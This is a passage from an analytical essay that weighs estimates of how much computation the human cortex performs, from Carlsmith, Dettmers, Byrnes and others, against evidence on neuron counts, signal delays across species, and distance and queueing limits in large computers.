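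Most axons don't thicken in this way. Liewald and colleagues note that many of the fibres between the hemispheres have about the same thickness in different species. If every axon grew in proportion to the brain, the white matter would become enormous. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* reports that its share of brain volume already rises from 11 per cent in mice to 27 per cent in macaques and 40 to 41 per cent in chimpanzees and humans. The human brain is more than three times as heavy as the chimpanzee's, so at least this last increase in size did not require a larger share for long-distance wiring. As a result, each part of the human cortex probably connects directly to a smaller fraction of the rest.

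A large brain therefore has a few fast routes and many slow ones. This suits work that is mostly local and only occasionally needs a fast signal from a distant region. The slow routes may even be useful. Cipollini and Cottrell cite evidence that a wide range of delays can make rhythmic activity between the hemispheres more stable, and Liewald and colleagues doubt that long delays are merely "a necessary evil".

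### Elephants, whales, primates and birds

An African elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's, but nobody thinks elephants are three times as intelligent. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) explains this by where the neurons are, without supposing that size itself reduces intelligence. The elephant examined had 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Its cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third as many as a human cortex, in twice the mass.

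The elephant's cortical neurons are also further apart than a human's. Its grey matter has about 3,700 neurons per milligram and a human's has about 21,500, so the average distance between neighbouring neurons is about 1.8 times as great in the elephant. Spacing alone doesn't rank species correctly by intelligence, however, because human neurons are about 1.8 times as far apart as those of a mouse. The number of cortical neurons gives a much more accurate ranking.

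Whales may be an exception. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37.2 billion neocortical neurons, almost twice as many as a human, and concluded that the number of neurons can't explain human abilities. If that is right, something else would have to limit the whale's intelligence, and the long distances signals travel in its brain would be an obvious candidate.

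That estimate for the pilot whale is now in serious doubt. Mortensen and colleagues examined ten whales, but they counted an average of only 198 neurons in each, in small samples of tissue, and multiplied up. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) used another method in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. They cut up half a brain, ground every piece into a liquid, stained the nuclei and counted them in drops of the well-mixed liquid. This gave 3.2 billion neurons for the whole cortex, a quarter of the 12.8 billion that the sampling method had given for the same species. If the pilot whale estimate is too high by the same factor, the true number is about 9 billion. The team's own prediction for the pilot whale, based on the brains of hoofed mammals, is about 3 billion. Both numbers are well below the human one. The new count comes from a single minke whale,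 though, and settling the matter would take a similar count in a pilot whale.

In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, so the number of neurons rises more slowly than brain mass. Primates largely avoid this because most of their neurons stay about the same size. Fox reports that the owl monkey has twice the brain mass of the marmoset and about twice as many neurons, whereas doubling brain mass in rodents adds only 60 per cent more neurons. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a 45-kilogram brain.

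The ideal comparison would be between animals with the same number of neurons but different distances between them, and a few pairs come close. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* reports that a giraffe and a rhesus monkey each have about 1.7 billion cortical neurons, but the giraffe's cortex weighs 390 grams and the monkey's 70. Rhesus monkeys seem more capable than giraffes, as one would expect if distance mattered.

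Olkowicz and colleagues found in 2016 that parrots and crows pack neurons so tightly that some have as many in the forebrain as monkeys with much larger brains. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues group the minke whale with macaws, macaques, baboons and elephants by number of cortical neurons, though a macaw's brain weighs about 20 grams and the whale's weighed 2.7 kilograms. Short distances between neurons may help explain why such a small bird can solve hard problems. But if distance were decisive, macaws should be far more intelligent than elephants, and there is no good evidence that they are.

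None of these pairs isolates the effect of distance. A giraffe and a monkey also differ in their hands, food and social lives, and tens of millions of years of evolution separate them. Whales have a differently layered cortex, and many need large areas of it to process echoes. No intelligence test is equally fair to a macaw and a whale. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth, whom Fox interviewed, thinks the best predictor of intelligence across species is the number of cortical neurons together with the speed of their activity. He may well be right, but the two vary together across many mammals. An elephant has both fewer cortical neurons than a human and longer distances between them, so its abilities can't show how much each factor matters.

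### Slower processing in more capable primates

Comparing primates with each other removes some of these differences, and in this comparison the species with the slowest responses is the most intelligent. *Cerebral cortical processing time is elongated in human brain evolution* (Itoh, Konoike and colleagues, 2022) measured how long after a sound a brain wave called N1 appeared in scalp recordings from 18 people, one chimpanzee, seven rhesus monkeys and four marmosets. N1 marks the point at which the cortex has picked out the start of a sound.

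| Species | Brain mass | Cortical neurons | Time to N1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmoset | 8 g | 0.24 billion | 43 ms |
| Rhesus monkey | 89 g | 1.7 billion | 51 ms |
| Chimpanzee | 376 g | 4.9 billion (predicted) | 59 ms |
| Human | 1,250 g | 16.3 billion | 104 ms |

Sound signals first reach the cortex after about 10 to 20 milliseconds in humans, macaques and marmosets alike, so the extra time must be spent inside the cortex. Itoh and colleagues tested whether distance or the number of neurons explained it better. The time to N1 fitted the number of neurons almost perfectly and the radius of the brain less well. The time to P1, an earlier wave, fitted the radius better than the number of neurons. Neither result is strong evidence, because there were only four species and one of them was represented by a single animal. The comparison is also valid only if N1 is the same event in all four species.

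The increase in delay is large and hard to explain away, but it didn't stop humans from becoming the most capable of the four species. Itoh and colleagues suggest that slower processing may have helped, because a cortex that combines sound over a longer period can pick out patterns such as those in speech. Slower processing is still a disadvantage for anything that requires a quick reaction.

*Evolutionary shaping of human brain dynamics* found a similar trade-off in a computer model based on the wiring of human and chimpanzee brains. The human network made more accurate decisions than the chimpanzee network when it had plenty of time, but less accurate ones when it had little. The paper attributes this to stronger inhibition in the human brain and less variety among its regions, so the result isn't direct evidence about distance. But it shows how a slower network can be better at difficult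 problems.

### Does faster processing make people more intelligent?

Among people, faster communication between brain areas seems to go with higher intelligence. Fox describes two studies from 2009. In one, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues used brain scans to estimate how many intermediate areas a signal passes through between one part of the brain and another. People with fewer steps tended to have higher IQs. In the other, Edward Bullmore and colleagues tested the working memory of 29 people, meaning their ability to hold several numbers in mind at once, and used magnetic recordings to estimate how quickly their brain areas communicated. The people with the most direct and fastest communication had the best working memory.

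Both studies are about how directly a brain is connected, not its size. A large brain with well-placed long connections can have fewer intermediate steps than a small one without them. Bullmore concluded that intelligence requires a brain to devote more resources to wiring than the minimum. Neither study shows that speed causes intelligence, because healthier or better-organised brains might be both faster and more intelligent.

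An experiment that changes people's speed can get around this problem. In *Faster, but not smarter* (2018), Anna-Lena Schubert and colleagues compared the effects of nicotine, which is known to speed up mental processing, with those of a placebo. The volunteers processed information faster after nicotine, but their scores on an intelligence test did not improve.

The nicotine experiment tests cause and effect better than any correlation could, and its result makes it less likely that speed explains most of the link with intelligence. But a dose of nicotine changes speed only slightly and temporarily. It doesn't shorten axons or make spikes travel faster, and a brain that developed around one set of delays might not benefit immediately from another. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen to someone whose brain had always been twice as fast, or ten times slower.

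### What carries over to machines

Some of Wen and Chklovskii's reasoning applies to any network whose wires take up space. If engineers tried to connect 10^10 components directly to each other, the wiring would push the components apart, as it does neurons. Large machines therefore need dense local connections and relatively few long ones, and work in which most communication is local will suit them best.

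These delays don't carry over to machines, because they depend on how fast a signal travels in a nerve fibre of a given thickness. The fully connected network three metres wide would take seconds to respond because its signals would move at about walking pace, but at the speed of light a signal would cross it in about ten nanoseconds. An optical fibre also doesn't have to be thicker to carry signals faster, so the cancellation that leaves the brain's delay proportional to √*N* doesn't occur. Signals do slow down in very thin metal wires on a chip because the resistance is higher, which gives chip designers a milder version of the neuron's problem. But they can change the material, add amplifiers or switch to light, while evolution, as Fox points out, has to keep working with parts that are half a billion years old.

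Machines also have queueing delays, which Wen and Chklovskii's model leaves out. Every long axon in the model is a dedicated line, so signals never have to wait. Chips send the traffic of millions of simulated connections through shared links, where a message can spend much longer waiting than travelling. Dettmers's complaint about networking is mostly about this kind of delay, and we can't learn much about it from the brains of elephants or macaws.

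## Estimates of how much computation the cortex performs

Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so nobody can measure the cortex's FLOP/s the way they can measure its energy use. Researchers must decide which events in the tissue count as computation and how many arithmetic operations each event equals. Their estimates range from about 10^13 to 10^21 FLOP/s, a factor of a hundred million. Most are for the whole brain, which has about five times as many neurons as the cortex.

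The first step of Dettmers's argument depends on where in this range the true figure falls. Carlsmith (2020) reports in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that the V100 accelerator cost about $10,000 at the time and could perform about 10^14 FLOP/s, while the supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10^17. Ten V100s would match the brain's arithmetic if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, but it would take 2,500 Fugakus if the brain performs 10^21.

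### Counting signals at synapses

The most common method multiplies the number of synapses by the average number of spikes each receives per second, and then by the number of operations needed to represent the effect of one spike at one synapse. With 10^14 synapses in the cortex, Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes per second, and one operation per spike, this gives 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. With the rival estimate of 9.6 spikes per second and 100 operations per spike, it gives about 10^17 FLOP/s.

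Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know when AI might match people. He multiplied 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 operations per spike, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

One operation may be enough because spikes are all the same size, so a program can simply add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's running total, without multiplying it by the spike. The numbers don't need to be very precise, since a synapse seems to have only a couple of dozen distinguishable strengths. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 allows for the way the response rises and fades. Sarpeshkar, whom he cites, treats each response as a filter that lasts 20 milliseconds and takes 40 operations.

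Many older estimates are higher because they assume more spikes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Lennie's energy budget rules out that rate because, as Carlsmith notes, even an average of 13 spikes per second would use more energy than the entire body does.

The count could be too high or too low. Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, cites evidence that about 90 per cent of a neuron's excitatory synapses have a negligible effect on its cell body. Leaving those out would cut the total roughly tenfold, although some of them may strengthen when the animal learns. The count could be too low if something important happens at synapses between spikes. A simulation that updates 10^14 to 10^15 synapses every millisecond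 makes 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, and each update may take several operations.

### Treating each neuron as a network

Dettmers thinks that counting signals at synapses misses most of the computation, because a single neuron is more like a small neural network. If enough charge builds up in one branch of a dendrite, the branch can produce its own spike, which amplifies the signals in neighbouring branches. He compares this to a convolutional network, a type of artificial neural network used mainly for images. Such a network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input and often keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. In his 2015 calculation, Dettmers treated every neuron as a convolutional network.

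His filters cover time as well as space, because charge lingers in a neuron before the cell pumps it out. People need 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably. That is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video, so he gave each neuron five time steps. The total for the whole brain comes from this product:

8.6 × 10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) = 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s

- 8.6 × 10^10 is the number of neurons in the brain.
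- 200 is the number of times per second that each neuron fires.
- 10,000 × 5 is the number of synapses on an average neuron, each over five time steps.
- 5 × 50 × 5 is the size of the filter: five branches on each of 50 dendrites, again over five time steps.

Dettmers calls the result a lower bound. It leaves out learning, glia, and the proteins and genes whose activity changes how a neuron responds. He expects these to add a great deal, since a cell contains about 10 billion proteins. But he also writes that this machinery mostly responds to demands lasting minutes to hours, and a program could update such slow processes far less often than spikes. Carlsmith's rule is that a process inside a cell matters only if it changes the signals the cell sends to others. By that rule, most of the 10 billion proteins might need no separate calculation.

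The estimate also depends little on the cortex. Dettmers believes that the cerebellum carries out almost all of the brain's computation, while the cerebrum carries out almost all of its important functions. The cerebellum's share comes mainly from its Purkinje neurons. He puts their number at about 100 million, each with 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites, and ten branches per dendrite. Multiplying those figures in the same way gives 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so about one neuron in 900 accounts for nearly half his total. The 50 billion granule neurons, which have about 15 inputs each, contribute only about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Even if all of this were right, it would be weak evidence that planning and language need 10^21 FLOP/s.

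Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, replied that the product counts calculations that no program would need to do. It pairs every synapse with every branch, although in most pairs the synapse is not on that branch or even on the same dendrite. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses and 250 branches, this gives 2.5 million combinations. But if each branch adds up the signals from its own synapses and passes on the total, the neuron needs only about 10,000 calculations for the synapses plus 250 for the branches, which is about 240 times fewer.

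Byrnes also objected to a factor of 25 in Dettmers's product, which comes from pairing each of the last five time steps at the synapse with each of the last five in the branch. He argued that a program could avoid most of this multiplication by keeping a few running quantities for each neuron and updating them at every step. He added that, at any moment, most synapses have received no spike for hundreds of milliseconds, which reduces the required computation by roughly another factor of ten.

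Together, the three corrections reduce the total by a factor of about 50,000, to 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Byrnes meant only to show that 10^21 was unfounded. He asks readers not to treat the lower figure as his own estimate and defers to Carlsmith's report for one. In December 2025 he added a note saying that he no longer stood by some details in the opening of his post but was more confident than ever in this part.

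Carlsmith's report includes a calculation by Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, that supports the first objection. A neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and then decides whether to fire might need 1,000 operations for the additions and ten for the decision, or 1,010. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and make a decision before the cell body makes the final one, the total is 1,120. The ten extra decisions raise the number of operations by only 11 per cent. Because dendrites form a tree, a neuron can't have more of these decision points than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

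This limit applies only if the program does some work for every synapse at every time step. In Carlsmith's own count, a synapse requires no computation until a spike arrives. If the synapse's dendritic branch still has to be recalculated every millisecond, a neuron with 100 to 1,000 branches could need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as the simple count suggests. Byrnes seems clearly right that Dettmers's multiplication is a mistake, but dendrites could still add a lot of computation.

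### How much work a single neuron does

Determining whether neurons fire can take about as much computation as simulating their synapses. Synapses outnumber neurons by thousands to one, but each synapse receives about one spike per second or fewer, while a simulation may recalculate the state of each neuron a thousand times per second. The amount of computation per neuron depends on how much detail the model includes.

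David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London published the best-known evidence for a high estimate in 2021. They used a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, including its branching dendrites and the electrical behaviour of its membrane. They fed varied patterns of spikes to the model's synapses and recorded when it fired. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's spikes to the millisecond from the same inputs.

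Reproducing the model neuron's behavior required a convolutional network with five to eight layers. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, channels at the synapses that let in more current when the dendrite around them is already active. Without these receptors in the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer version of the network performs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to imitate one cell. For 10^11 neurons that comes to 2 × 10^21, slightly more than Dettmers's total. His table of neuron models shows how far the answer depends on which one a researcher picks:

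| Model of each neuron | Operations | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold, as in most AI systems | 1 per 10 ms | 10^13 FLOP/s |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model | 13 per ms | 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks ion currents | 120 per 0.1 ms | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Beniaguev's deep network | 10^7 per ms | 10^21 FLOP/s |
| Detailed model that Beniaguev's network imitates | perhaps 10^10 per ms | perhaps 10^24 FLOP/s |

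The last two rows describe the same cell. The deep network reproduces almost exactly when the detailed model fires, with roughly a thousandth of the computation, so the amount of computation the detailed model uses does not measure how complicated the cell's behaviour is. Beniaguev and his co-authors expected that another kind of network could reproduce that behaviour with even less computation, and they published their data so that others could try.

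Beniaguev's network has about 10 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it computes each output afresh from a long stretch of past input. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) instead built a unit that keeps a small set of running memories. Each memory fades over time, and a small network updates all of them as new spikes come in. With about 20 memories and 53,000 parameters, this unit passed the accuracy threshold Beniaguev had set. A second version first added up the inputs that lay close together on the same branch, and it needed only about 8,000 parameters.

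That is about 1,200 times fewer than the original network. If the number of operations falls in proportion, the total for 10^11 neurons drops from 2 × 10^21 to about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The total for the cortex's 16 billion neurons would be about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This conversion is rough, but it lowers the estimate from the strongest evidence for 10^21 FLOP/s most of the way to Carlsmith's range.

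The smaller units also support Byrnes's reasoning, because they use fading memories instead of a long record of time steps, and simple addition within a branch works nearly as well as letting every synapse interact with every other. They also weaken one of Dettmers's reasons for using convolution. He knew that simulations often use methods that need less computation, which track how charge changes from one moment to the next, and that these reproduce the activity of real neurons well. He rejected them because he thought they generally couldn't learn. The fading memories of Spieler and colleagues closely resemble those methods, and they can be trained by backpropagation, the standard training method for artificial networks.

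This result has two limits. The version with 8,000 parameters requires information about which synapses are neighbours, and it performs worse if that information is wrong. The cell it imitates is also a computer model. Nobody can record every input to a living neuron, so it is hard to check whether that model responds as a real neuron would to the patterns of input it receives in a working brain.

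Estimates also depend heavily on the accuracy required. Carlsmith lists a 2003 study in which a two-layer network explained 94 per cent of the variation in the output of a detailed pyramidal neuron model, and a single-layer network explained 82 per cent. Much of the computation in Beniaguev's experiment may go toward predicting each spike to the millisecond. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain uses such precise timing or relies mostly on how often neurons fire.

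Complicated neurons may still be useful. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) connected many of these memory units into networks and trained them to predict text one character at a time. They fixed the total number of parameters and varied how many units shared them. Networks with a moderate number of fairly complicated units did better than those with many simple units or a few very complicated ones. When they quadrupled the number of parameters, the best design went from 512 units with 15 memories each to 1,024 units with 25 each.

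Dettmers could fairly take this as a sign that the complexity of cortical neurons has a purpose. But it doesn't support a higher estimate of the brain's total computation, because every network in the comparison was given the same amount. The experiment suggests how best to divide a given amount of computation, and the brain's total could be 10^15 or 10^21 with either kind of neuron.

### Estimates that don't count synapses or neurons

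All the estimates so far use what Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method, which identifies the events in the brain that matter and adds up the computation needed to represent them. He also considered three methods with different starting points.

In the functional method, a researcher finds a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, then scales up the machine's computation to estimate the whole brain's. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that doing the retina's job takes 10^9 calculations per second, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. Eric Drexler compared the brain with deep-learning systems for vision, speech and translation and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough. This method has the advantage of measuring what the brain does instead of how it does it. But the retina passes signals almost entirely in one direction, unlike the cortex, and nobody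 knows exactly what share of the brain's work a translation program does. Carlsmith gave these estimates less weight for reasons like these.

The communication method starts from the traffic between neurons. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* proposes comparing brains and computers by how many connections in a network they can send a signal across each second. Carlsmith quotes a range of 0.18 × 10^14 to 6.4 × 10^14 for the brain. Some supercomputers perform about 600 FLOP for each connection they cross, and applying that ratio to the brain gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The ratio is the weak point because it describes how engineers balance arithmetic and communication in a supercomputer, and a brain could have a very different balance. Levy and Calvert's energy audit gives reason to suspect a difference, since it assigned 35 times as much energy to communication as to computation.

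The brain's energy use provides another estimate of its computation. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, describes a 1989 calculation by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. Merkle estimated that a spike uses 5 × 10^-15 joules each time it jumps between gaps in an axon's insulation. A brain with 10 usable watts could therefore power 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. Merkle thought this was about equal to the number of synaptic operations per second, and his final range was 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second.

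The physicist Karlheinz Meier divided the brain's 20 watts equally between spikes and synapses. If 10^11 neurons each fire once per second at 10^-10 joules per spike, they use 10 watts. If 10^15 synapses each receive one signal per second at 10^-14 joules, they use the other 10. This implies 10^15 synaptic operations per second. However, only about 8 of the 20 watts are available as ATP, and upkeep takes much of that, so the true number of signals is probably several times lower, unless each one uses less energy than Meier assumed.

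Neither calculation is independent of the simple count, because both also estimate how many signals the brain sends, using energy to limit the answer. They don't establish how many FLOP to count per signal, and they can't show whether a dendrite does anything complicated with the spikes it receives.

Sandberg also used the Landauer limit to calculate a ceiling, an approach Carlsmith calls the limit method. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit gives the largest number of irreversible operations the brain could perform per second. Sandberg got 1.6 × 10^22, but he used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, which is too low for body temperature. The correct value, about 3 × 10^-21 joules, lowers the ceiling to about 7 × 10^21.

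Dettmers's figure of 1.075 × 10^21 is uncomfortably close to this limit. A brain that performed that many operations could erase only about six bits per operation, even if it wasted no energy, and Levy and Calvert estimate that neurons use about 10^8 times the minimum energy per bit. Dettmers could reasonably answer that the brain doesn't literally do floating-point arithmetic, and that simulating a physical process can take far more operations than the process itself has bits to erase. But then 10^21 measures the computation needed to simulate the brain on a computer rather than what the brain does.

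Sandberg's other calculation suggests how far apart those two quantities could be. In one simple model of a neural network, each spike destroys about one bit of information, equivalent to a single yes-or-no decision. If each of the brain's 10^11 neurons spikes about once per second, the brain would lose about 10^11 bits per second, which is one ten-billionth of Dettmers's figure.

### How far to trust 10^15

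Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent. He thought running a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron, at 10^17 FLOP/s, would be more than necessary.

He held these views loosely, and there are good reasons to. Biologists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. By any of these estimates, simulating the worm's neurons takes very little computing power, so the obstacle must be a lack of knowledge. In another study Carlsmith cites, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated computer chip from the 1970s. Although they could observe and alter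 every part of the chip, they could not work out how it processed information. Engineers fully understand that chip, so methods that fail on it may well miss something important in a dendrite.

Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter. Many of the people Carlsmith consulted expected simple models of neurons to be adequate, but they were not a representative sample, and he suspected that his selection favoured low estimates. At a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, the consensus fell between levels of detail that would need 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s, but that group was not representative either. Several experts told Carlsmith that views on the question, sometimes including their own, depend a lot on gut feeling and training. Some researchers start with the simplest model that has worked and ask for proof that it leaves out anything important, while others start with all the biological detail and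 ask for proof that any of it can be removed.

Carlsmith's figure also covers only arithmetic. He assumed that the machine has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy, and Dettmers expects large machines to fall short on both. He left out training too, which in machine learning takes far more computation than running the finished system. A low estimate therefore weakens the claim that the cortex has an enormous lead in compute density, but it doesn't show that ten V100s could think.

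### Imitating a mechanism and doing its job

People easily confuse the computation needed to predict a system's behavior with the computation the system can perform. Beniaguev's network shows that it takes a deep network to predict when a pyramidal neuron will fire, but this doesn't mean the neuron can do whatever a deep network can. Carlsmith gives the counterexample of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't be used to do a supercomputer's work.

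Beniaguev and his co-authors suggested trying to teach a real pyramidal neuron a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons are powerful. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that it could work. A result from Spieler and colleagues suggests he may be right. Their unit needed 53,000 parameters to imitate the cortical cell, while the unit they trained to add two spoken digits had 186,000. They report that the addition task needs a more complex unit than the imitation does, and they point out that no neuron has to imitate another neuron.

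When researchers know what a neuron does, they can compare the computation needed to simulate it with the computation needed to do its job. Locusts have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects. Its dendrites and cell body appear to multiply two inputs by adding their logarithms and then exponentiating the sum. Simulating the ion currents that do this would take about a million operations per second even for a single Hodgkin–Huxley compartment, and much more for the full dendritic tree. A computer can multiply two numbers directly in one operation.

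The whole brain can be just as inefficient. Sandberg notes that a person needs about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer needs microseconds.

Carlsmith compares his project to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. A builder who works out how many bricks would do the work of the steel can become confident that 100,000 are enough, but still won't know whether 10,000 would do, because one bridge isn't enough to tell how efficient bridges can be. The estimate for the brain could also be too low if the imitation it is based on leaves out something essential.

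Dettmers needs a lower bound, and none of the methods provides one. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested deriving one from how fast a person could simulate a computer by hand. By that method, the person can do at least as much as a computer of that speed. But people work through instructions so slowly that the bound is too low to be useful.

A better candidate is an idea that Christiano suggested to Carlsmith. People can do so many different things that there are probably at least some tasks for which the brain uses most of its resources and its methods are close to the most efficient possible. For those tasks, the brain's computation would be close to the minimum required. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea, and nobody has identified such a task. Dettmers would also have to show that general intelligence depends on such a task, since a machine could fall short of the brain at one demanding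 skill and still do most of what people do.

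## Whether distance would slow a much larger machine

Dettmers gave two reasons why engineers can't make up for weaker hardware by building more of it: signals can't travel faster than light, and networks of chips scale badly. The first is easier to check because the calculation requires only a distance and a speed.

### A computer the size of the moon

One reader of *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* responded by imagining a computer the size of the moon. A neuron takes about 5 milliseconds to pass a signal to the next, the reader wrote, and light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time, a little less than the moon's radius. The parts of such a machine could therefore exchange signals as quickly as neurons do if no connection were longer than about 1,500 kilometres. The moon has more than 10^22 times the volume of a human cortex.

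The reader knew that nobody could build this and wanted only to give a sense of scale. The comparison favours the machine because it allows all 5 milliseconds for travel and none for computing. A synapse adds only about 1 millisecond, but light travels 300 kilometres in that time, which is still far more than the width of any data centre.

Machines send long-distance signals through glass fibre, where light travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of its speed in empty space. Van Blooijs and colleagues found that signals take at least 20 milliseconds to travel between regions of an adult's brain. In that time, a signal in fibre covers 4,000 kilometres, about the width of Australia. It crosses a site one kilometre wide in 5 microseconds (millionths of a second), while a spike moving at 3 metres per second covers 15 micrometres, roughly the width of a neuron's cell body.

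Light takes about five microseconds to travel through a kilometre of fibre, which is a long time for a chip, though perhaps not as long as its clock speed suggests. The clock in an A100 ticks more than a billion times per second, but *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out that the chip does very little in one tick. It needs about 30 ticks to reach its nearest shared memory and 200 to 350 to reach the next level. Even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes about 4.5 microseconds, including setup. A kilometre of fibre after each multiplication would therefore roughly double the time for the smallest jobs and add proportionally less to larger ones. In a network with 1,000 layers and a kilometre of fibre between consecutive layers, the fibre would add about 5 milliseconds.

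Distance can still make extra chips useless for a given job. Suppose that each chip, with its share of the power and cooling equipment, takes up a square metre of floor. A site with *P* chips is then √*P* metres wide, and a signal in fibre crosses it in 5√*P* nanoseconds (billionths of a second). If a single chip would need a time *W* for one step of the job, and every step ends with a signal crossing the whole site, then *P* chips take

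*t* = *W*/*P* + 5√*P* nanoseconds

for each step. Adding chips shrinks the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest when *W*/*P*, the time each chip spends on its share of a step, is half the crossing time. On a kilometre-wide site with a million chips, that is 2.5 microseconds, less than an A100 needs for its smallest matrix multiplication. Dettmers is right that a job has a maximum useful number of chips, but distance alone sets that number very high. It also rises with the size of the job: one that is eight times as large can use four times as many chips.

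Many jobs don't need a signal to cross the site at every step. *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* includes a suggestion to lay out a network so that each block sends results only to the next. The delay between neighbouring blocks then stays the same however large the machine is. With a steady stream of separate inputs, all the chips stay busy, but each input still has to pass through every block in turn.

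### Faster networks have to be smaller

At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Shainline (2018), in *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic*, worked out a more general relation between the speed of a network and its greatest useful size. Groups of neurons often fire in rhythm, and some neuroscientists think that the cortex uses slow rhythms to combine information from distant areas. Shainline assumed that two neurons can take part in the same rhythm only if a signal can get from one to the other within a single cycle. If signals travel at speed *v* and the rhythm has *f* cycles per second, they can be at most *v*/*f* apart. Dividing that distance by the width *w* of a neuron gives the number of neurons that fit in a row, so the whole network can have

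*N* = (*v* / *wf*)^*n*

neurons, where *n* is 2 for a sheet and 3 for a solid block. Doubling the speed of the rhythm cuts the largest possible sheet to a quarter.

Shainline tested the formula on the human cortex, using a signal speed of 2 metres per second, neurons 2.4 micrometres wide and a rhythm of 6 cycles per second. The formula gave 19 billion neurons, close to the true 16 billion. This match supports the formula less than it seems to, because Shainline had calculated the width of a neuron from the area of the cortex and its number of neurons. The test therefore only compares that area, 0.095 square metres, with the square of the distance a signal covers in one cycle, 0.111 square metres. The rhythm ranges from 4 to 8 cycles per second, so the formula could give anything from 11 billion to 43 billion neurons. Lennie's figure for the area is also twice Shainline's.

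The trade-off between speed and size doesn't depend on that match. If signals travelled at the speed of light, a network running at a million cycles per second could be 300 metres wide, about the size of a large data centre. At 20 million cycles per second, it could be only 15 metres wide. At the cortex's 6 cycles per second, it could cover the surface of the Earth.

Shainline had in mind a machine that computes with superconducting circuits and sends signals as flashes of light. Its synapses would be about a thousand times as wide as those in the brain, and a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across would hold 200 million of them. A network with the cortex's 10^14 synapses would need 500,000 wafers, which laid side by side would cover about 35,000 square metres, nearly 200,000 times the area of the cortex. Light would cross a square of that area fast enough for the network to run at about 1.6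 million cycles per second. Dettmers expects this kind of machine, far larger than a cortex because its parts are less dense, to fail. But the distances across it would still allow it to run hundreds of thousands of times faster than a cortex.

If the network ran as slowly as the cortex, it could have about ten billion times as many synapses. *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V* (2018), an earlier paper on the same technology, gives a ratio of a trillion because it counts neurons instead.

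Nobody has built such a network, and Shainline thought the hardest near-term problem would be putting light sources, detectors and electronics on the same chips. The calculation leaves out the space for optical fibres and liquid helium, so Shainline supposed that the true ratio might be only the square root of ten billion, or 100,000.

Distance would slow a large enough machine even if its signals travelled at the speed of light. Shainline imagined a network spread over the asteroid belt, where signals could take several seconds or more to pass between asteroids. The part of the network on each asteroid would have to think separately, and messages between the parts would be like conversation between people.

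### Queues, switches and flat chips

Most of the delay in a real machine can come from switching and queuing rather than distance. A message between chips passes through switches, which read its address and forward it, and it waits whenever other messages are ahead of it.

Végh and Berki (2020), in *Do we know the operating principles of our computers better than those...*, illustrate the problem with a network of four neurons. One neuron sends a signal to two others, which both send their results to a fourth. In the brain, each neuron has its own axon, so the two results can travel at the same time. In a computer where all four share one line, the second result has to wait for the first, and each neuron added to the middle layer adds another result to the queue.

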